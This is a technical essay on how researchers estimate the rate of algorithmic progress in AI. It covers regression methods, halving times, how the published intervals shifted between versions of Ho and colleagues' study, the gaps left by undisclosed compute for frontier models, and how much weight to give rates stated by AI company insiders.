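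In this calculation, nearly all the progress comes from more efficient use of data and almost none from more efficient use of parameters. That split is unreliable because the 95% intervals for a (−0.058 to 0.032) and b (−0.002 to 0.080) both include zero. Refits that give a higher value for one usually give a lower value for the other, so their combined effect is much better established than either alone. In the Epoch AI survey, Anson Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters. The study is therefore weak evidence that better data drove progress, although experiments such as Patel and Han's also support that conclusion.

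### Why time and compute are hard to separate

Newer models had better algorithms, but they were also larger and had more training data. If every team had increased its dataset at exactly the same rate, dataset size could be predicted from date alone. A regression could then estimate only the total yearly improvement, k(g + d), and any value of g would fit equally well with a suitable k. Models that are unusually large or small for their date make it possible to estimate g and k separately.

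For a simple regression on log dataset size and date, the standard error of k is proportional to

1/√(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 2.3 times what it would be with no correlation. A sample of 231 models is then about as informative on this point as 44 models whose size had nothing to do with their date. The same lack of variation makes selection bias worse, because Whitfill's formula for that bias has the variation in dataset size around its time trend in the denominator.

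The data term in Ho and colleagues' equation shows how strongly g depends on k, which is β here. With the dataset growth inferred earlier (d ≈ 0.95), the total improvement from this term is 0.040 × (0.90 + 0.95) = 0.074 a year. In the table, that total stays fixed while k varies across its 95% interval.

| k | g = 0.074/k − 0.95 | Annual gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.023 | 2.27 | 9.7× | 3.7 months |
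| 0.040 | 0.90 | 2.5× | 9.2 months |
| 0.062 | 0.24 | 1.3× | 34 months |

The published interval is narrower than this, probably because errors in the parameter term partly offset errors in the data term. But the lopsided shape is typical. A low k gives a very high annual gain, and a high k brings g close to zero, where the halving time becomes extremely long.

A confidence interval in months isn't meaningful if g can be negative. Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis without Transformers, which left 127 models, and got a halving time of 8.8 months with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that the compute needed for a given loss rose. The interval's ends correspond to annual gains of 0.76× and 1.27×.

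This interval covers fast progress and fast decline, although it looks like a range from slow decline to slow progress. A halving time just above zero means extremely fast progress, and no progress means an infinite halving time. The interval therefore contains every gain above 1.27× and every gain below 0.76×, but excludes everything in between, including no change. Ho and colleagues correctly conclude that the result is not statistically significant, which an interval for g would have shown directly.

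### Results from other equations

Ho and colleagues compared 15 equations, each fitted at six strengths of regularisation (a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero), for a total of 90 variants. In some equations only parameters or only data become more effective over time. Others have separate coefficients for each collection of test text, or exponents that change over the years.

They ranked the variants by leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting each equation to all models but one, predicting the loss of the one left out, and repeating this for every model. In the preprint, the best variant had an average squared error of 0.0485. They preferred a variant with an error of 0.0486 because it has fewer coefficients and a single rate of progress. Most of the other variants had errors between 0.049 and 0.054, while equations with no algorithmic progress had errors between 0.063 and 0.067.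 The sample therefore gives good evidence that algorithms improved, but little basis for choosing among the equations that describe how they improved.

The ten best variants together gave a median of 7.8 months, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Even this interval understates how much the choice of equation matters, because the ten variants seem to include only five or six different equations, with the rest being repeats that use a different penalty.

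For the conference version, Ho and colleagues checked their data again, corrected the errors they found and reran everything.

| Analysis | Preprint: median halving time in months (95% interval) | Conference version: median halving time in months (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3, 90%) |
| Several equations combined | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5, 90%) |
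| Floor on loss included | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8, 90%) |
| Vocabulary size included | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8, 90%) |
| Similar results within a paper allowed for | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9, 90%) |
| Every pass through the data counted, one assumed if unknown | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2, 95%) |
| The same, with less credit for repeated passes | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4, 95%) |
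| Transformers excluded | 8.8 (−30.6 to 34.8) | – (−11.7 to 8.0, 90%) |

The preprint's medians all lie between 7.8 and 9.2 months. Their agreement is evidence that the modelling choices that differed between the analyses mattered little. It isn't evidence that the estimate is right, because all the analyses use nearly the same models and an error in the data can move the medians together. Every median that appears in both versions fell in the later one, some by a lot.

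Ho and colleagues also made a rough check with the threshold method. For the performance level of Megatron-LM, a language model from 2019, the halving time was 14.9 months in the preprint and 11.7 months in the conference version. The preprint also gave 5.9 and 6.9 months for two other models, and the conference version gave 16.6 months for a third. They do not rely on these figures, which depend on the chosen level and on very few models.

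Ho and colleagues left one equation out of their combined estimate, partly because it treats a model with a single parameter and 10²⁴ tokens as equal to one with 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens. Much like the simple regression equation given earlier, it uses total compute instead of separate terms for parameters and data. It produced halving times of one to five months, or about 5× to 4,000× a year. They also reported that it predicted far worse than any other equation.

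The second reason holds only for the preprint, where the equation's error was 0.72. In the conference version the error is 0.055, which is lower than for the equations without algorithmic progress and not far above the main candidates. The text still describes it as far worse. The theoretical objection is sound, but an equation that fits almost as well can give a rate many times higher, so anyone who uses the simple form should check it against one with separate terms.

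### How 5 to 14 months became 2 to 22

People cite at least three intervals for this one study.

| Source | Interval as stated | Equivalent or more exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 5 to 14 months (95%) | 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8× to 6.4× a year |
| Conference version | 2 to 22 months (90%) | 1.7 to 22.5 months, or 1.4× to 133× a year |
| Epoch AI survey, 2026 | 1.5× to 64× a year (95%) | 2 to 22 months |

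The preprint's interval comes from the preferred equation alone, while the conference version's headline interval combines many equations. Ho and colleagues changed how they combined equations, taking the best variant of each instead of the ten best variants overall, which gives more weight to differences between equations.

The wider interval in the Epoch AI survey probably comes mostly from reporting several equations instead of one, since the preprint's combined interval was already 1.5 to 17.6 months. Ho attributes the wider interval to the updated data, which probably explain less of the change.

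The confidence levels are also inconsistent. In the conference version of Ho and colleagues' paper, the main text describes 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 95% interval, but the abstract and an appendix call it a 90% interval. The 90% label is almost certainly right, because a footnote gives wider ranges for the same two estimates, 2.4 to 14.8 months for the preferred equation and 0.9 to 24.6 months for the combined one, and compares them with the preprint's 95% intervals. Elsewhere, the paper gives nearly the same range for the preferred equation, 2.6 to 14.8 months, as the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

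The survey's range of 1.5× to 64× a year is what 2 to 22 months converts to, so the interval it labels 95% is apparently a 90% interval. The 95% interval of 0.9 to 24.6 months would convert to 1.4× to about 10,000× a year. Rounding 1.7 months to 2 also cuts the upper limit from 133× to 64×. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end, with good reason, because values like these mostly mean that the fit could barely separate the effect of algorithms from that of scale.

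Ho also mentions in the survey that Parker Whitfill found an error in the study's code, but that it did not change the numbers very much. Ho doesn't describe the error or give figures before and after the correction.

### The 22,000× figure

Ho and colleagues got their 22,000× gain by extending the estimated trend from 2014 to 2023. They started in 2014 because the earliest model in their dataset with known training compute came out that year. Over nine years, that gain is 3.0× a year, or a halving time of 7.5 months, which matches the combined estimate in the conference version. The preprint also reports 22,000×, but its combined estimate of 7.8 months would give only about 15,000× over exactly nine years.

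Small differences in the halving time become very large over this period:

| Halving time | Where it comes from | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months | Slow end of the preprint's interval | 190× |
| 8.4 months | Preprint, preferred equation | 7,400× |
| 7.5 months | Conference version, combined | 22,000× |
| 6.1 months | Conference version, preferred equation | 210,000× |
| 4.5 months | Fast end of the preprint's interval | 17 million× |

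To observe a gain of 22,000× directly, researchers would need a 2014 model that used 22,000 times as much compute as an equally good 2023 model. Nobody was training on that scale in 2014, so the figure is untested, though the lack of such a pair is not evidence against it. Ho and colleagues say they have no compelling evidence that a very small model with every modern improvement could match a much larger one.

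Later work, including that of Gundlach's team, often treats the 22,000× gain as covering 2012–2023, the years spanned by the whole sample. Spreading the gain over those eleven years lowers the rate from 3.0× to 2.5× a year and lengthens the halving time from 7.5 to about 9 months. If progress was 3.0× a year from 2012 onwards, the total would be about 200,000×. The part that Gundlach's team leave unexplained would then be about 60× instead of 6.5×, which makes it a poor target for experiments to explain, since its size depends so much on the starting date.

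The estimated gains from individual improvements also changed between versions. The Transformer's gain rose from 7.2× (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) to 9.6× (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). The gain from Chinchilla scaling fell from 1.75–4× to 1.25–1.6×, depending on model size. In their online summary of the preprint, Ho and colleagues wrote that Chinchilla scaling was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress. With the revised gain and a halving time of 7.5 months, it would be equivalent to about two to five months.

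The study still concluded that scaling mattered more than algorithms. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to split the improvement from one model to another into contributions from each factor. A Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. These shares were calculated from the central coefficients alone, so their range reflects differences between pairs of models, not statistical uncertainty.

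### The same method on image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu had used a similar method in 2022 on 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet. Their equation predicts accuracy from the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data. The halving time is again a ratio:

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 × (effect of log compute / effect of one year)

The two coefficients are 0.154 and 0.159, which gives a halving time of 8.1 months. The published estimate is 8.95 months because it is the mean of many refits, and a few very long halving times raise the mean. The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, so it extends about three times as far above the published estimate as below it.

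Erdil and Besiroglu also published a 95% interval of 0.25 to 2.15 for the yearly growth of log effective compute, which converts to halving times of 3.9 to 34 months. Percentiles should convert exactly, so this interval and the published one for halving times probably come from different sets of refits. Each set apparently contained only 100 refits, so each end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme results on that side. The confidence level for the coefficients is also unclear, since it is given as 95% in the table's heading but 90% in the text below.

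The fit was unstable. Quite different sets of coefficients fitted the data about equally well, and in 2–5% of refits a different set came out best. Erdil and Besiroglu made the fit more stable with priors, which are assumptions that favour moderate coefficients. Part of the precision therefore comes from these assumptions rather than the data.

They also assumed a constant rate of progress, because they had too few models from the early years to estimate a separate rate for each of those years. They warn against concluding that progress was constant. The halving time also varied with the accuracy threshold, from 7.7 months at 60% to 0.67 months at 88%, which was close to the best accuracy at the time.

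The estimates of about 9 months for image classifiers and 8 for language models are weak evidence of a shared rate, because the studies have two authors and most of their method in common, and both intervals are wide. The interval for image classifiers also includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, as Epoch AI points out. The data are consistent with similar rates in the two fields, but also with rates that differ severalfold.

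### What a bootstrap interval covers

Both studies calculated their intervals by bootstrapping. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size at random from the original, with replacement, so some models appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then refits the equation to many such samples and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting estimates as a 95% interval. If the equation is right, the interval shows how much the estimate might change with a different set of models from the same source.

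Ordinary bootstrapping treats models as independent. In Ho and colleagues' data, the prediction errors of models from the same paper had a correlation of about 0.45, so ten models from one paper carry much less information than ten from different papers. Resampling whole papers instead of single models accounts for this correlation.

| Source of uncertainty | Bootstrap of one equation | Several equations combined |
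|---|---|---|
| Which models happened to be in the sample | Covered | Covered |
| Choice of equation | Not covered | Covered only for the equations tried |
| Definition of training data | Not covered | Covered only if the definition also varies |
| Selection of which models get trained and published | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bias from errors in compute, parameters or data | Not covered | Not covered |
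| Differences between the test and useful abilities | Not covered | Not covered |
| Changes in the rate after the sample ends | Not covered | Not covered |

Random errors in the inputs add some spread to the refits, but they also flatten k in every refit.

Assuming a constant rate of progress can hide a change in that rate even within the sample. Ho and colleagues let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the change in every case, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. They found no strong evidence of a general acceleration, though their sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

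### Reporting a range across equations

The combined uncertainty has two parts. If each equation gets equal weight,

total variance of g = average variance within equations + variance between their central estimates

Suppose three equations that predict about equally well give annual growth rates, in natural log units, of g = 0.7, 1.0 and 1.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The middle one alone would give 2.7× a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.5× to 4.9×. Together, the three have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.14) = 0.48, which gives 3.0× a year, with an interval from about 1.2× to 7.7×. More than half of the combined variance comes from the choice of equation, which is not included in the first interval.

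The calculation is easy, but the result depends on which equations go into it:

- **Choosing the equations.** It is best to list them before looking at the rates they give, and to count near-duplicates once. An analyst who drops an equation for giving an implausible rate should report that rate and how well the equation predicted.
- **Working with g.** Averages and percentiles of g remain meaningful when some values are zero or negative. The analyst can convert the ends to annual gains afterwards, and to halving times only if both ends are positive.
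- **Labelling the interval.** The report should give the confidence level, the number of refits and whether the interval describes one equation or several. Rounding should come last, especially for short halving times.
- **Separate checks.** Results that depend on a different sample or definition, such as the one without Transformers, are more informative side by side than averaged into the total.

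A combined interval is still not a true 95% interval, because nobody knows whether the right equation is on the list or whether all the equations deserve equal weight. A fair summary of Ho and colleagues' study is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 7.5 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90% range of 1.7 to 22.5 months across the equations they tried. That summary should include the caveats that the range does not account for selection bias or systematic errors in the data, and that the sample without Transformers is too small to establish any progress.

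## Estimating progress without data on closed frontier models

A confidence interval does not account for models missing from the sample, and recent samples lack many of the most capable ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their leading models. Analysts can leave these models out, rely on outside guesses, or combine public information about them with measurements from open models.

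### What developers no longer publish

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey that uses Epoch AI's data, lists parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration as undisclosed for several of the largest recent models from these three companies. Without those numbers, neither of the usual ways to calculate compute works directly. The largest published parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably because the companies with bigger models stopped reporting their sizes.

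*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. It covered models including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and found that training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when several companies revealed their training FLOP for the first time, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Part of that fall comes from a stricter test, with 55 new questions, and a different list of companies. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6 × 10²³ training FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

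Epoch AI's database doesn't show what share of frontier models have a usable compute estimate. It has a compute figure for 38% of all its models, but most of those are far from the frontier. It also marks 138 models as "frontier", which Epoch AI's documentation defines as the top five by training compute at release. (The *AI Models* page uses the top ten instead.) A model without a compute figure can't be ranked this way, so every model marked "frontier" necessarily has one. A better measure would be the share of each year's most capable models that have a "Confident" or "Likely" estimate.

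Some closed models have training compute estimates, including some from developers that disclose little. xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP, although xAI tied for the lowest score in the transparency index, 14 out of 100. A rival may have passed that level earlier without outsiders being able to tell.

### Borrowing the return to compute

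In the formula g = (yearly growth in capability)/k − d, only k, the return to compute, requires models whose individual compute is known. Benchmark scores are public even for closed models, and d can come from a general trend. Researchers can estimate k from an open model family such as Llama, because the models in each generation differ in compute but share nearly the same methods.

The figures given earlier from Ho, Denain and colleagues (a capability gain of 0.55 a year and an average k of 0.168) imply that effective compute grows 26-fold each year. If training compute grew 4.5× a year, algorithms contributed the remaining 5.9×. If it grew only 3×, algorithms contributed 8.8×, and if it grew 6×, they contributed 4.4×. The calculation doesn't require compute figures for individual closed models, but an error in the general trend in training compute directly changes the estimate of algorithmic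 progress.

Using Llama's k for closed models assumes that each doubling of compute produces the same improvement for closed and open developers. They don't have to be equally efficient, since a company that needs a third of the compute at every level of capability has the same k as its rivals. The assumption could fail if the closed companies' methods benefit more from scale. Their k would then be higher than Llama's, and using Llama's value would overstate algorithmic progress. The Llama generations also predate reasoning training, whose returns may be different.

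Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute, which suggests that no leading company has a large secret advantage. This mildly supports treating developers alike. However, they could include only models with known dataset sizes, so the finding is weakest for companies that publish little about their models.

### A capability scale from 38 benchmarks

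To get a measure that covers both weak and strong models, Ho and colleagues fitted one equation to 1,324 benchmark scores:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Few models were tested on all 38 benchmarks, but each had results on more than three, and the benchmarks they share link old models to new ones. The units are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set D_b to 0 and α_b to 1 for WinoGrande, a test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

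A single capability score can't capture every difference between models. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding benchmark than their score predicts and worse on one that uses images. But the overall trend is fairly stable. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the frontier's yearly gain mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that the big companies advertise than on others. That gap equals two or three months of progress, but it could be due to chance.

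The next step was to calculate, for every model with a compute estimate,

b = C_m − k × ln(training compute)

This b measures algorithmic quality. If it rises by Δb a year among the most capable models, the annual efficiency gain is e^(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues borrowed a value for k, but they still needed each model's compute figure to calculate its b, so they excluded closed models without one.

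### How much the answer depends on k

Each of the three Llama generations supplied four models. The table adds three other ways of finding k that the study includes.

| Source of k | k | Annual gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama, first generation | 0.18 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7× to 50×) |
| Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, distilled models included | 0.15 | 8× (4× to 20×) |
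| All models together, ignoring date | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×) |
| All models together, allowing for date | About 0.12 (implied) | 20× (7× to 40×) |

The intervals in the family rows reflect only how well a line fits the trend in b. They leave out the uncertainty in k, which was estimated from four models.

A lower k raises the estimated annual gain, exp(Δb/k), in two ways. It reduces the denominator, and it increases Δb because compute then explains less of the improvement. For Llama 2, Δb is 0.26 and k is 0.20, which gives 3.7× a year. Replacing only k with Llama 3.1's 0.12 gives 8.7×. But the lower k also raises Δb to 0.40, which brings the gain to 28× with these rounded inputs, or 20× as published.

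Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result because it is far above earlier central estimates and they can't explain it. As far as they know, Meta didn't distil the smaller versions. They kept the result because they had no strong reason to exclude it. Its distance from earlier estimates is a weak reason for distrust, since those estimates have their own problems. Averaging only the two older generations would give a k of 0.19 and a gain of about 4.4×, so including Llama 3.1 accounts for roughly a quarter of the headline 6×.

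Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, about 15 trillion tokens, which is far more than is efficient for the small models. This does not explain the puzzle, because correcting for it raises the estimated rate. The 405-billion-parameter model took about 50 times as much compute as the 8-billion one, but according to Hoffmann's scaling law, the most efficient runs that reach the same two losses would differ in compute by a factor of about 90. The same difference in capability would then cover a wider range of compute, which lowers k further.

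The two estimates that pool all models are biased in opposite directions. Ignoring the date makes k too high, as Ho and colleagues point out, because larger models tend to be newer and have better algorithms. Controlling for the date avoids that problem, but random errors in the compute figures make k too low. The true rate for these models plausibly lies between 2.7× and 20×, unless selection bias is large.

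Ho and colleagues also compared models that used nearly the same compute, within a factor of √2 of a chosen level. Capability at fixed compute rose by a median of 0.4 a year, ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 depending on the level. This check needs k only in the last step, where dividing by k = 0.168 converts 0.4 to about 11× a year. Including distilled models in the main method gave 5×, and neither result narrows the range much.

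### The estimate from time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues replaced the capability scale with the time horizon, which measures task length in human working time. The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so their natural logarithm grew by 1.19 a year.

In these units, k is about 0.454, meaning that 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. Dividing 1.19 by 0.454 gives 2.62. Subtracting the published g of 1.265, or 3.5× a year, implies that compute grew about 3.9× a year. With that compute growth held fixed, the estimate of g would fall to 2.8× a year if k were 10% higher and rise to 4.7× if k were 10% lower.

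Whitfill and colleagues estimated k from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. They inferred most of the models' time horizons from benchmark scores, but also had direct measurements for Llama, which METR had made less carefully than usual. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they adjusted for inefficient splits between parameters and data.

The line still seemed to flatten at the top. If returns to compute shrink with scale, the k that applies to leading models is lower than 0.454 and progress was faster than 3.5× a year. Whitfill and colleagues say time horizons have the advantage of including post-training and being closer to economic value than loss is. But they advise caution in applying a k estimated from two open model families to other models.

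The two studies nearly agree about k, even though their estimate looks inconsistent with the 20× that Ho and colleagues got from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues found that one more unit of capability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times longer. On that conversion, Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 becomes 0.44, close to 0.454. The studies differ mainly in their estimates of how fast capability grew. A capability gain of 0.55 a year converts to annual growth of 2.0 in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 1.19 in the longer METR trend. The conversion is approximate, but the gap is too large for rounding to explain.

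Timing is a likely cause. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. If k stayed at 0.168 and compute kept growing 4.5× a year, algorithmic progress would have jumped from 1.8× to 13× a year. That jump may be partly spurious, since their test found accelerations in 38% of simulations that contained none. It may also partly reflect reasoning training, whose effect can't be separated from other improvements using a k estimated from an older family of open models.

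Errors in the time horizons also affect the estimate. According to a March 2026 analysis by METR, a model's time horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, mainly because the test has only about 230 tasks. If a six-year trend ended at a horizon twice as long as the true one, the estimated annual gain would be about 1.3 times the correct figure. The same error over two years would make it 2.1 times the correct figure.

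### When a missing model changes the trend

The threshold method depends on knowing which model reached a score first and how much compute it used. If that model is closed and has no compute estimate, the method uses the first model that has one, which may have used much more compute than the score required. Grok 3 probably replaces o1 in this way on the steepest line in Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

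That line falls at roughly 20,000× a year if measured only from its two ends (330-fold in just under seven months). If o1 reached the same score two months earlier with a fifth of Grok 3's compute, the fall would be 66-fold over nine months, or about 270× a year. Both rates are too extreme to take literally, but o1's unpublished compute figure could change the result by a factor of nearly 80.

Grok 4 and GPT-5, the pair that gives the absurd rate of 5¹² a year, are an even clearer case. Different companies made the two models, and companies can differ in efficiency at the same point in time. Dividing that difference by the 29 days between the releases (9 July and 7 August 2025) gives a rate of progress that neither company achieved.

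Grok 4 may not have been the first model to reach its capability level. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses a rescaled version of the scale described above, OpenAI's o3-pro, released on 10 June, scores 148.7, while Grok 4 scores 147.4 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. The uncertainty ranges for o3-pro and Grok 4 overlap, so their order isn't certain. But if o3-pro took as much training compute as GPT-5, the compute needed to match Grok 4 did not fall between June and August.

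### Which way the omissions push

Missing models at the start of a trend line tend to make progress look too fast, because the model used instead usually came later, used more compute, or both. This error is largest on short lines. Missing models at the end tend to make progress look too slow. If a closed company has since reached the same score with less compute than any open developer, the recorded minimum compute is too high and the line is too flat.

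Discussing Scher's results, Shah expected missing data to generally bias estimates downwards, except for trend lines that start with models like Grok. This seems right if the closed companies have some of the best algorithms, because the data would then omit the most efficient models.

Progress also looks too slow if the most efficient developers gradually stop publishing. Suppose the leading companies are three times as efficient as everyone else, and the sample includes them at the start of a three-year period but not at the end. A true gain of 3× a year would then appear as about 2.1× a year. If the companies that stopped publishing were less efficient than the rest, progress would look too fast.

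For lines that cover less than a year, the upward error is probably the more serious one, as the o1 example suggests. Over several years, an inefficient first model matters less, and the changing mix of developers could easily outweigh its effect.

### What partial disclosure would fix

Companies could make these estimates much better without publishing full details of their models. To find k for a closed family, an analyst needs only the ratio of compute between two models trained with the same recipe:

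k = (difference in capability)/ln(ratio of compute)

A company could therefore reveal that its large model took 20 times as much compute as its small one and keep both totals secret. The ratio should be large, so that errors in the capability difference affect k less. With k at 0.168, an error of 0.05 in that difference changes k by 13% if the models' compute differs tenfold and by 6% if it differs a hundredfold. The smaller model also must not be distilled from the larger one, because the comparison would then measure the effect of distillation as well as compute.

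Training compute totals for a few older models would help the threshold method most. A figure for o1, even one accurate only to within a factor of two, would settle whether Grok 3 is a reasonable starting point. Separate totals for pre-training and reasoning training would also show how much of the recent acceleration came from compute that current estimates leave out.

Company-wide figures are a partial substitute. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI compared this spending with the estimated compute of the models each company released about three months later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and running models.

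Such figures can supply d if final training runs take a constant share of a company's research compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their theoretical model. If that share halved over two years because experiments or data generation took more of the total, d would be too high and the estimated annual gain would be too low by a factor of 1.4.

Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to make companies more open about many of these topics. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher in the group's index, but mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use the models, which doesn't help estimate compute.

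## Weighing claims made by people inside AI companies

People at the leading AI companies know many of the compute figures that outsiders have to estimate. Few have publicly given a rate of algorithmic progress, and those rates are mostly round numbers with no stated method.

The best-known figure comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that in 2020 his team had published an estimate of 1.68× a year, and that "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year". The older figure matches Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image classifiers. Amodei gives no calculation for the newer one. He says only that progress has probably sped up, and links to another estimate.

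Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a figure of 3× a year for progress from post-training. According to the Epoch AI survey, Anthropic calls this an "informal estimate" and gives no reasoning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2×, in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner relied largely on published research for that number, so it adds little evidence from inside a company.

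| Insider figure | What it probably covers | Nearest public estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 4× a year | Cost of pre-training, including cheaper hardware | Ho and colleagues (2024): 2.7× a year, or 3.9× if hardware costs also fall 30% a year |
| Anthropic's policy: 3× a year | Post-training | Ho and Berg: about 10×, once, from reasoning training |
| Aschenbrenner: 3.2× a year | Mainly pre-training | Ho and colleagues (2024): 2.7× a year |

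### How much of the gap is real

Amodei's 4× probably includes more than algorithms. Just before giving it, he says that the 1.68× leaves out "efficiency and hardware", and he counts new generations of chips among the things that make training cheaper. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, he called the same figure a "cost decrease". If hardware costs fall 30% a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues used to adjust prices, algorithms account for the remaining 2.8× a year. That is almost the same as the 2.7× that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training. Amodei's figure is also about pre-training, because his essay treats reasoning training as a separate development.

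Scher's median of 16× a year looks much higher than 2.8×, but it includes some post-training. Multiplying 2.8× by the 3× in Anthropic's policy gives 8.4×, which leaves an unexplained factor of 1.9 between that figure and Scher's median. Scher measured catch-up, which distillation speeds up, and Scher's best-supported trend line gave 8.6×. At the low end, Patel and Han's 1.57× a year comes from runs far smaller than Anthropic's. When the figures cover the same things, there is no clear sign that insiders believe progress is faster or slower than outsiders have measured.

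This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figures aren't independent. In the Epoch AI survey, Anson Ho supports a rate of "several times per year" partly by citing AI companies' results for computer vision and partly by citing Amodei. But Amodei started from one of those results, and he had seen at least one other estimate.

### What insiders know

Insiders still have advantages. They know how much compute each run took, including failed runs, and they know about unpublished methods. They can also change one part of a recipe and retrain the model at a scale few outsiders can afford.

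Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds improvements that act as "compute multipliers". Small ones of about 1.2× are frequent, medium ones of about 2× turn up sometimes, and very large ones of about 10× are rare. Two medium ones or eight small ones would be enough for 4× in a year if their effects multiplied. Experiments by Gundlach's team suggest that the effects often don't multiply, so someone who remembers a year's successes and multiplies them will probably overestimate the total.

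Many ideas also fail when a company scales them up. The Epoch AI survey quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing software innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Some of these ideas probably work only in small models, and others may never have worked at all. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that have no effect, and each measured gain has a random error of 5%. The ten best will each appear to make training about 9% more efficient, or 2.4× together, but a large run that uses all ten will save nothing.

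An insider who has seen the results of large runs has much better evidence than one who has seen only small experiments. A listener can't tell from a remark like "maybe 4×" which kind of insider made it.

### Why the speaker's interests matter

Amodei wrote the essay to defend US export controls on chips. He argued in part that DeepSeek-V3, a cheap and capable Chinese model, was a normal step on an existing trend, and a high rate of progress makes that easier to argue. He calculated that a year of progress at 4×, with a further 2× for DeepSeek's weaker performance, would make a training cost eight times lower "on trend". At 2.7× a year, with the same 2× adjustment, the normal reduction would be 5.4×.

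DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million. Amodei put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's" but declined to give the exact cost. His argument holds at either rate if Sonnet cost $30 million, which is 5× DeepSeek's figure, but only at the higher rate if it cost $45 million, which is 7.5×.

AI companies don't always have an interest in a high figure. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic will meet it when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. A company may want investors to think it is progressing quickly and still prefer to stay just below a threshold like this.

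In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. By early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has.

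### What a doubling at Anthropic would mean

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to check how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They had access to internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

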